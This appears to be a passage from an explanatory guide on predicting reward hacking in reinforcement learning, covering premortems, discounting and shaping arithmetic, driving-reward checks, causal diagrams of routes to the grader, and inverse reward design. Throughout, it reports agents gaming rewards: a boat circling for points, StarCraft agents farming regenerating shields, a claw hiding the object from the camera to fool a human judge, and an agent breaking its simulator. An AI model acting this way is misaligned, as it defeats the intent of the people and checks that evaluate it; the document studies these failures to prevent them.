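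According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's 2007 article, which cites the study in support of the technique, instead says that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

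A team that would have listed ten exploits might list thirteen after a premortem, but the extra three help only if one of them is an exploit that training would find, or leads the team to a repair that blocks such an exploit. The 1989 result doesn't show how often that happens. Collins describes the academic literature on premortems as thin, and this was the only study that Klein cited. A premortem still takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but holding one doesn't justify reducing an estimate of the remaining risk by 30%.

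Engineers often use a more systematic method, *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which the team asks how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. This should catch a jammed sensor or a broken gripper. It works less well for reward hacking, because the parts may all work. The robot's sensor counted correctly when the bin-tipping started, and the Start button worked normally when Murphy's program paused Tetris. It is more useful to ask what else the system could do with each part to earn reward.

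Slovic and colleagues give a list of ways in which expert risk assessments have missed disasters. It isn't a controlled test of failure mode and effects analysis, and they call the evidence anecdotal, but several of their examples have close parallels in reward design:

- **Parts that affect each other.** The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. In the same way, a point per toy and a movable bin are each harmless until they share a room.
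- **Safeguards with a shared weakness.** At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their cables ran close together. Two AI graders that accept the same bad answer offer little more protection than one.
- **Reactions to the safeguard.** Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also encourage people to build on the flood plain, and average yearly losses can end up higher than before. Bolting down the toy bin likewise sent the robot to the bookcase.

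The same table includes human error and damage that builds up slowly. A checklist would probably be better if it included all of these as prompts. But someone answering a prompt such as "could the parts interact?" would still have to think of the interaction.

### How far this carries over to rewards

Direct evidence about reward designers is scarce. Apart from Booth and colleagues' 30 participants, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) had 14 robotics experts design rewards for simulated driving, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between rewards for a version of Hungry Thirsty. The samples are small and the tasks are simple. Booth and colleagues could also check rewards against a true objective, which designers often can't write down. He and Dragan had no true reward to compare with, so they counted seven kinds of bad behaviour,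 such as collisions and driving off the track. That is reasonable, but it misses any bad behaviour that isn't on the list.

Booth and colleagues also asked people to design a reward, not to predict how it would fail. Their results show that people often don't notice a faulty reward, but provide less evidence about whether someone who suspects a fault could predict the resulting behaviour.

The psychological studies fill some of this gap, since listing exploits is a lot like listing reasons why a car won't start. If anything, reward design looks harder, because the mechanics had years of experience with such failures, while a designer may be working with a system that nobody has used before. In the fault-tree study, the mechanics estimated how many failures in 100 had each cause, and Tversky and Koehler report that unpacking affects probabilities more strongly than such frequencies. A designer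 who asks whether one particular robot will misbehave is judging a probability, so she may neglect unlisted exploits more than the mechanics neglected unlisted faults.

Leaving an exploit off a list can also make it more likely to occur, which isn't true of leaving a car's ignition off a diagram. If a designer lists five exploits and blocks all five, any exploit that training finds afterwards must be one she didn't list, so all of the remaining risk is in the category that people neglect most easily. Training also selects for high-scoring behaviour, so an exploit that seemed to deserve 5% of her concern may end up accounting for nearly all of the system's behaviour.

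Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. Someone who predicts how much training can happen before a model exploits a reward is making a roughly similar estimate, usually with less theory and experience.

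Reward designers have one advantage over the doctors, who couldn't repeat a case. In a small enough environment, designers can calculate what a reward favours before training anything. Booth and colleagues identified the 16 faulty rewards this way. The participants knew the same grid and the same four numbers, but they mostly relied on their judgment and a few training runs.

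## Which failures can be calculated from the reward and the environment?

In an environment as small as Hungry Thirsty, a computer can find the best policy for any reward. Most environments are larger, but a designer can still calculate the proxy return of the behaviour she wants and of some behaviours she wants to avoid. If one of the bad behaviours has a higher return, she knows without training anything that the proxy fails under strong enough optimisation.

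Some behaviours are worth checking for almost any reward. The system might repeat a loop that gives reward on every lap, stall, end the run early, or do nothing. Calculating their returns also makes the designer add up rewards over time, which most participants in Booth and colleagues' study didn't do.

### A boat race with no need to finish

The best-known example of an agent looping to collect reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained with the score as its reward, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared.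 It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as much.

To predict this by calculation, someone would have needed to know that the targets come back, how many points a lap of the lagoon earns, how long a lap takes, and how many points a normal race earns. OpenAI's post doesn't give these figures, but an invented version of the game shows how the calculation works.

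Suppose that circling pays 5 points a second for ever, while finishing pays 1,000 points once, at second 60, and ends the run. With a discount factor of γ per second, the returns are

circling: 5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5 / (1 − γ)

finishing: 1,000 × γ⁶⁰

| Discount factor per second | Circling | Finishing | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.904 | 52 | 2 | Circling |
| 0.984 | 312 | 380 | Finishing |
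| 0.995 | 1,000 | 740 | Circling |

The game and the points are the same in every row, and only the horizon (how far ahead rewards still count for much) changes. Finishing has the higher return only when γ is between roughly 0.971 and 0.992. Below that range, the prize is so far away that discounting removes most of its value. Above it, the small rewards for circling add up to more than the prize. A designer who saw her boat circling might reasonably raise γ to make the finish line count for more, but if she went straight from 0.904 to 0.995, circling would still have the higher return.

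It is easy to choose a horizon as short as the one in the first row by accident. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, says that the algorithms in deep reinforcement learning papers usually use a discount factor of 0.99 or less. That factor applies at each step, and a driving agent often takes ten steps a second. At that rate, a factor of 0.99 per step is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per second, and a reward 23 seconds away counts for only a tenth of its value.

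Knox also separates two discount factors that are easy to confuse. One belongs to the task and defines good performance. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, often lower because that makes training more stable. A designer should calculate with the first to check whether her reward describes the right task, and with the second to predict what training will push the system towards. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) likewise lists the choice of horizon and the definition of the reward as separate sources of risk, and argues that designers should consider such risks before a system runs.

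Even a correct calculation doesn't show that training will find the loop, since hitting three targets just as they reappear takes good timing. But the designer can check, without any numbers, whether anything in the environment gives reward and then reappears. The targets in CoastRunners did, and knowing that would have been enough to predict the kind of failure.

### When it pays to lose

Now suppose the designer changes the scoring to make the boat hurry. The boat loses 1 point per second and gets 40 points for finishing at second 60, and the run ends if it sinks. Without discounting, finishing gives a total of 40 − 60 = −20. Hitting a rock and sinking at second 10 gives −10, and floating for a five-minute run gives −300. Sinking has the highest total of the three, and the total is higher the sooner the boat sinks.

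She could fix this by awarding more than 50 points for finishing, or by giving back 1 point for every second, so that finishing earns 40 and both of the others earn nothing. The second repair adds the same amount to every reward. Knox explains that this leaves the best behavior unchanged only when all possible runs from a given state have the same length. When runs can end early, a penalty per step gives the agent a reason to end them, and a positive reward per step gives it a reason to prolong them.

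The same check applies to doing nothing. One of the published driving rewards that Knox reproduces, from 2020, deducts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time. Counting only these penalties, a car stuck at a dangerous junction loses no more by driving into traffic than by waiting until time runs out.

### Paying for progress

Many loops that an agent can repeat for reward arise when designers add smaller rewards along the way to help a learner that, like a beginner at NetHack, almost never reaches the goal. Adding these rewards is called *reward shaping*. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling.

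*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an older example. An agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

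Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical example of the problem. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point and returns the bicycle to where it started, so it can repeat this forever.

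The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for each step away from the goal. A step forward still gains 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, she adds

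F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The theorem says that the policies that were best before she added F are still best afterwards, and that no new ones join them.

To see why, take γ = 1 and follow a loop from A to B to C and back to A. The added rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the potentials cancel. The same happens on a loop of any length, because the agent leaves every state it enters.

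With discounting, the cancellation works over the whole run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but it comes one step later, so it counts for γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so on down the line. After n steps the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Adding the same number to every policy's return can't change which policy has the highest return. Klassen notes that nearly best policies also stay nearly best.

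*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the result as a breakthrough, because earlier shaping, including the bicycle's, had changed the best policy in unpredictable ways.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus can't be written in terms of potentials, it may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The test can therefore identify a risky bonus, but it is a poor predictor of failure because the bonus may still be harmless where the designer plans to use it. For example, a bonus of one point for each toy put in the bin fails the test because the robot loses no points for taking a toy out, so it could collect points repeatedly by removing and replacing the same toy. That loop can't occur if the robot can't get toys out of the bin.

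Designers still overlook the need to deduct points when progress is undone. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so instead of finishing these units off, the agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again. If the researchers had deducted points whenever a shield recovered, each round of recovery and damage would have earned roughly nothing.

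### What the theorem leaves open

Shaping that satisfies the theorem preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, all the reward came from hitting targets, so there was no separate reward for finishing that careful shaping could have preserved. With a deduction for each item removed, the household robot would gain nothing by tipping out the bin, but it could still earn a point for each book it put in.

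The designer must also give every possible ending of a run the same potential, normally zero. Suppose the potential rises to 9 near the goal, and the run ends if the bicycle falls over. An agent that rides almost to the goal and then falls would keep the 9 points it collected on the way, unless the fall returns the potential to zero and so subtracts them.

When there is no discounting, the proof in Klassen's slides assumes that every policy eventually ends the task. His own bicycle example breaks this assumption because the bicycle can go back and forth forever, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, although the bonuses still cancel. Knox says people often overlook this assumption and a second one, that the agent stores a separate value for each state. Agents that use neural networks estimate the values of states they have never visited from those they have, so what they learn can depend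 on the shaping even when the best policy doesn't.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

A designer can apply the same arithmetic used for loops to another kind of failure, a single disastrous event. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information missing from them.

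| Check | What to ask | What the driving papers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a method instead of a result? | 13 of 19 clearly did, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank two runs as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerance of risk | How often could the system fail and still come out ahead? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
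| Learnable loopholes | Does a bad habit seen in training earn more than the same run without it? | One racing car kept to the middle of the track when it should have taken a faster line |
| Missing attributes | Which results does the reward ignore? | Passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count anything twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
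| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Incomplete description | Could someone else reconstruct the whole task? | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while Knox and colleagues treat the last four as warnings. The loophole check needs a trained agent, so it comes too late for a forecast. The checks on order and risk can be done by hand.

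The check on order compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, so it would be unfair to judge it by the standards of a real road.

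In Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point when it crashes, so it ends with 3 points, while a parked car has none. One of the published rewards he reproduces, from 2019, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision. A car that drives at 80 kilometres an hour for eleven steps and then crashes still ends with 1 point.

### How many crashes a reward will tolerate

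A reward can put crashing below parking and still accept far too much risk. Suppose that a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing costs 50. These are Knox's figures, and the order is right. But if a car succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%, it averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

points a trip. By this reward, it is better to send out a car that crashes on every tenth trip than to leave it at home.

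To find the limit, let p be the chance of success at which driving and parking earn the same:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues convert this figure into distance with the formula

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The 0.5 is there because the car gets halfway before it crashes. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the reward breaks even at one crash every 55 kilometres.

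One of the two rewards that passed the first check, from a 2018 paper about crossing junctions, gives 1 point for getting across and deducts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small time penalty, it breaks even at ten successful crossings per collision. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still break even. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, since Knox and colleagues took the rate of collisions reported to the police and multiplied it by 37 to allow for alcohol. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

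Under each of these rewards, a safe trip still earns more than a crash, so a car that can drive safely has a reason to do so and won't necessarily crash constantly. The calculation predicts what happens when safety involves a trade-off, such as when the car isn't yet good enough to avoid crashing or when a risky manoeuvre saves time.

There is also a practical argument for small crash penalties. The car drives badly at the start of training. If it crashes on half its trips, it averages −20 points under Knox's figures, and it can improve its score by staying parked. A larger penalty makes the agent more likely to settle on this before it has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they suggest starting with a reasonably competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

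### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A designer can extend these comparisons from two outcomes to a longer list. She ranks several runs from best to worst, works out the return of each, and counts how often the two orders agree. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, by Muslimani and colleagues, turns this into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. (A *trajectory* is the record of one run from start to finish.) If there are no ties, a score of this type is

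(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that the reward has everything backwards.

With Knox's driving figures, a designer might rank four options from best to worst: a successful trip (return 10), staying parked (0), a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash (4), and a certain crash (−50). The reward orders five of the six pairs correctly but puts the gamble above staying parked, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

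If she raises the crash penalty to 100, the gamble averages −1, which is worse than parking, and the score rises to a perfect 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty still averages 4.5 points under the new reward, which is better than staying at home. She would surely have objected to that too, but she hadn't included it on her list.

To compute the score, the designer needs to know only which outcomes she prefers, not the true reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all runs begin in the same state and every ending has a potential of zero, because it then adds the same amount to each return. She can also check the score before she starts adjusting the reward to suit one learning algorithm. The score's main weakness is that all pairs count equally, so misranking two nearly identical parking manoeuvres lowers it as much as misranking parking and a crash.

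### Drawing the routes to the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader works as intended. A system could also earn reward by interfering with the grader or with the information it receives. A designer can look for this possibility by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, a method that Tom Everitt and colleagues have developed. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward, and others for whatever lies between them, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another.

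She then picks something that the system shouldn't control and looks for a route that runs along the arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. If there is no such route, the system can't gain by controlling it, whatever the numbers are. If there is a route, it might. The household robot has at least two:

- robot's action → toys in the bin → sensor's count → reward
- robot's action → what passes in front of the sensor → sensor's count → reward

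The designer had the first in mind. The second would let the robot earn points by waving a single toy in front of the sensor. She could remove the second by placing the sensor where only an item that stays in the bin can trigger it.

Some routes can't be removed. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person watched a robotic claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to have a grip. A diagram would have shown a route from the claw's position, through the picture, to the person's judgment and the reward. But a real grasp earns the reward by the same route, since nobody can judge a grasp from a picture that the claw doesn't affect. The researchers kept the route and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

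The diagram is better at ruling tampering out than at predicting it, because almost any grader that watches a system's work will have some route to tampering. To predict whether the system will use that route, the designer would also need to know how often a fake grasp fools the viewer and how hard faking is to learn compared with real grasping.

### Behaviours that nobody listed

All of these methods depend on what the designer thought to include. If a run of the invented boat race instead lasts exactly five minutes, with no discounting, finishing straight away earns 1,000 points and circling throughout earns 1,500. A designer who compares only these two policies will predict that the boat never finishes. But circling for four minutes and then heading for the line earns 1,200 + 1,000 = 2,200. Her arithmetic was correct and she was right that the boat would circle, but she hadn't considered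 the best policy.

A designer can also get the environment wrong. Whidden wanted an agent playing Pokémon Red to explore, so he rewarded it for reaching screens that looked sufficiently different from those it had already seen. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent instead stayed in a part of the starting town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing new combinations, which earned the reward. Whidden fixed this by requiring a bigger difference between screens. He could have predicted the problem by calculating the return for standing still, but only if he had accounted for the movement on screen, since an unchanging screen would earn nothing.

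Potential-based shaping is a partial exception, because its proof covers every policy, including those that nobody has imagined. The proof can be this general because it shows only that the bonus will do no harm, and the original reward may still be a bad one. In the StarCraft work, after the researchers removed the exploit involving regenerating shields, their agents found a way to break the simulator itself. A calculation based on the rules of the game would have missed this, since the bug isn't in the rules, but a program that searches the running simulator for high scores might find it.

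## What does a proxy reward leave undetermined in a new setting?

To calculate what a reward favours, a designer has to describe the environment, and she can't describe every environment her system might end up in. But she can ask which parts of the reward her tests have checked. If she tuned it on maps of grass and dirt, the tests give her some reason to trust how it treats grass and dirt. They didn't check the value it gives to any other terrain, which depends on how she happened to write the reward.

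*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that treats a proxy reward as evidence about the intended objective, but only for the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never considers lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward literally, it may drive straight in.

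Like Alice, at least 11 participants in Booth and colleagues' study had rewards that worked in one layout of the grid and failed in another.

### Working backwards from the reward

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behaviour it produces in her training environment serves what she really wants. To state this precisely, we need a few symbols:

- M̃ is the training environment.
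- φ is a list of feature counts for a run, such as the number of grass squares the robot crossed. A reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, written w·φ.
- w̃ is the list of weights in the proxy that Alice wrote, and φ̃ is the average feature counts when the robot follows that proxy in M̃.
- w is a candidate for the weights she really wants.
- β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one that works well in M̃.

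The probability that Alice would write w̃ if she really wanted w is then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φᵢ) over every proxy i that she could have written. Without this term, a candidate that gave high reward to all behaviour would always look likely. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the *prior*, the probability of the candidate before seeing Alice's reward, and the left-hand side is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. Alice's weights affect the posterior only through φ̃, the behaviour they produced in training, so two proxies that produced the same behaviour in training give the same posterior.

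Z(w) is hard to compute because it sums over possibly infinitely many proxies, and each one requires working out how the robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies plus the candidate itself. The second sums over all possible runs instead of proxies, as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. This treats the proxy's behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

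### What Alice's choice reveals about lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. Alice's reward gives 10 points for reaching the target and deducts 1 for each square of dirt and 2 for each square of grass. The robot would earn 4 points on the dirt route and 2 on the grass route, so it takes the dirt route.

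Suppose she chose from four possible rewards, which deduct either 1 or 2 points for grass and either include or omit a 20-point penalty per square of lava. The map has no lava, so the lava penalty doesn't affect the robot's route. The robot crosses the dirt under both rewards that deduct 2 points for grass, and crosses the grass under both that deduct 1.

Now take three candidates for what she really wants, with equal priors and β = 1. For the first two, the probability that she would write the reward she wrote is

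exp(4) / (2 exp(4) + 2 exp(2)) = 0.44

| What Alice might want | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance of writing this reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass, ignore lava | 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Avoid grass and lava | 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Treat grass like dirt, ignore lava | 4 | 6 | 0.06 | 6% |

Alice's choice is strong evidence that she dislikes grass, since it lowers the third candidate's probability from 33% to 6%. But the first two candidates, which differ only on lava, remain equally likely. Alice left out a lava penalty, but she would have been just as likely to leave it out if she hated lava.

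### Planning for the worst plausible reward

On a new map, the shortest route crosses one square of dirt and two of lava, and the only other route crosses six squares of dirt. Alice's reward gives 9 points for the shorter route and 4 for the longer one. With the lava penalty, the shorter route would get −31.

Averaging over the plausible rewards often fails. If lava might be good as well as bad, with −20, 0 and +20 points per square equally likely, the shortcut is worth −31, 9 or 49, which averages 9. The robot would drive through the lava, exactly as if it had followed Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the average always discards the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with a single average reward.

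They instead sample several sets of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest score is highest, a form of *risk-averse planning*. The shortcut's lowest score is −31 and the detour's is 4, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot also avoids good surprises. If the lava were replaced with gold that Alice would value at 20 points a square, the robot would still work with the same numbers, so it would take the detour for 4 points and miss 49. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of "a giant pot of gold".

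Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point of each reward is set. Suppose one plausible reward gives 10 points for turning left and 4 for turning right, and another gives 3 for left and 4 for right. Left's worst score is 3 and right's is 4, so the robot turns right. If scores are instead measured relative to turning left, left scores 0 under both rewards, while right scores −6 under the first and +1 under the second, so the robot turns left. The robot's choice changes even though the difference between left and right is the same as before under each reward. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the zero at the average feature counts from training. They suspect this worked because their test maps were so similar to the training map.

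Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a related approach without inferring what the designer meant. They start from a reference policy and consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations that this policy visits. After rescaling the rewards, they train a new policy to maximise its score under the worst of them, which is

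rJ − √(1 − r²) × √(D − J²)

where J is the policy's average proxy reward and D measures how far the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits. With r = 1 the second term vanishes and the policy simply maximises the proxy. With a lower r, it loses more for straying into unfamiliar situations. In places the reference policy never visits, the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad, so the policy has to stay away from both lava and gold. Across five environments, this approach had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalises straying.

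### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on grid maps that they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot touched lava, using four versions of the problem:

- **Forgotten terrain.** The robot could recognise lava, but Alice had tuned her reward on a map without any.
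- **Disagreeing sensors.** Two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. This stands in for reward hacking, where two measures that used to agree come apart.
- **Raw observations.** The robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers for each square that varied with the terrain. Alice fitted her reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target.
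- **Classified observations.** This was the same, except that a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, and Alice's reward used the labels.

Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava reliably in the first two versions and about as well in the third. The fourth was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The paper shows the rates only as bar charts.

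The experiments compared the two approximations of Z(w) only with each other and with a robot that followed the reward literally. A robot with a simple rule against entering unfamiliar squares might have done just as well, since touching lava was the only failure counted. The case in which the sensors disagreed is a better reason to prefer the method, because each sensor reported a familiar terrain and only the combination was new.

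The same reasoning applies to the household robot. If the designer tests it with the bin bolted down and only toys within reach, a point per item dropped and a point per toy put away produce the same behaviour. Once the bin can tip, they reward different behaviour. The inference would show that her tests give her no reason to trust the count of dropped items in a room with a loose bin, though it wouldn't predict that the robot will tip the bin.

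### Asking about second-best behaviour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be better than avoiding everything uncertain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose the questions.

In their example, Alice wants an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best ticket in the training set, a $7 non-stop flight. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them. Her finished reward shows which ticket is best, but not how she would rank the others.

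The program therefore offers her a small set of rewards and asks which she would rather use. Here, one would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the $8 one reveals the missing penalty. The program picks each question by its expected *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about what she wants.

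Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on ticket-buying and on a 10 × 10 grid, with 20 features in each. After as few as five answers, even small questions chosen at random led to better choices in new environments than full inverse reward design, and choosing the questions actively improved the results further. The program often recovered the true reward completely. But all the questions concerned a single training environment, so the method can't learn the weight of a feature missing from it. The program could ask Alice about overnight flights because some were on sale, but if a training map had no lava, it would have no way to ask about lava.

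### Choosing the next environment to test

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan deal with this by choosing new environments for the designer to look at. Their program repeats these steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments she has seen so far. (In an easier version, it only has to work in the newest one.)
2. The program updates the probabilities of the candidate rewards with the formula from inverse reward design, using 500 sample rewards to represent them.
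3. It draws 64 possible environments at random.
4. For each environment, it works out what the sample rewards would lead the car to do, and estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce the uncertainty.
5. It shows her the environment with the highest expected information gain, and she revises her reward.

Suppose the two candidates that differ only on lava each have a probability of one half. A map without lava gives no information about which candidate is right, because both lead to the same route. The same is true of a map with lava in a far corner that no sensible route crosses. A map with a tempting shortcut through lava would settle almost completely which one is right, since Alice would see the robot drive in and add a penalty.

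The program tends to find failures without searching for them directly, because the current reward has a good chance of being wrong where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour.

He and Dragan used a simulated car that had to merge into the left-hand lane of a three-lane road, with two other cars and two traffic cones in varying positions. The cars and cones could be arranged in about 274,000 ways, too many for a designer to check. With simulated designers, the program's choices led to better rewards than random arrangements or the most crowded ones. In one environment it proposed, the car crashed on a fairly empty road that someone looking for hard cases would probably have skipped.

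The researchers also had robotics experts, all from their own institution, revise rewards over four rounds. The program's choices again led to the fewest violations of the seven driving checks. The car passed every check in some of the environments that the experts rated most clearly as edge cases, including several where it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have missed these environments.

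However, the method takes a lot of computation, because each round requires solving 32,000 planning problems, one for each of 500 rewards in each of 64 environments. This took four minutes with a simple car model, but training a reinforcement learning agent 32,000 times would be impractical. He and Dragan leave open how to combine the method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

### When the inference misleads

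All of these methods can produce high confidence in the wrong answer if the true reward isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example: if terrain is described by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the true reward depended on combinations of features but the program considered only simple weighted sums. The program's uncertainty fell while its choices in new environments stayed poor. Including more complex candidates largely solved the problem, but a designer can't tell from low uncertainty whether she needs them.

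A missing feature causes a similar problem. Raw observations helped in Lavaland because the 50 numbers looked different for lava, but a camera that can't detect heat wouldn't reveal a hazard that differs only in temperature. The method from He and Dragan lets the designer add a feature later and recalculate everything from her earlier rewards. She still has to notice that the feature is missing, and the program would never show her a pedestrian because it only rearranges cars and cones. This resembles the fault tree with missing branches, except that here the program omits the same things as the designer.

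The model of the designer can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her mistakes as random, whereas most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of rating each state by itself. A low β allows for poor designers, but it doesn't describe systematic errors like this one.

Being wrong about which options the designer considered is more dangerous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes paying more. In the paper's simulations, most such errors had little effect on the robot's behaviour, but the worst kind led it to believe the opposite of what it should have.

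For example, suppose the program's records wrongly include the lava map among Alice's tests. If she had tested that map and hated lava, she would almost never have written a reward that sent the robot along a route worth −31 to her, so her missing penalty would look like near-certain proof that she doesn't mind lava. Inverse reward design therefore needs an accurate record of the environments the designer had in mind, which few designers are likely to keep.

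Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may not be a true reward to infer. They imagine a supervisor who confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, so any reward that seems right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch. They propose inferring which states she expects the robot to reach or avoid, since these expectations still apply when she is wrong about the environment. The example seems to depend on rewarding the choice of switch. If she could reward the robot for arriving at the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. Still, designers often reward actions, as in the driving papers that rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane.

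Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object to the assumption that the designer's reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour. They also doubt that people can easily supply prior probabilities for rewards. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, collects feedback on which of its runs are better or worse than a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. This needs fewer assumptions about the designer, but it detects failures after training has produced them rather than predicting them. That may still be early enough to protect users.

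### Rewards written by language models

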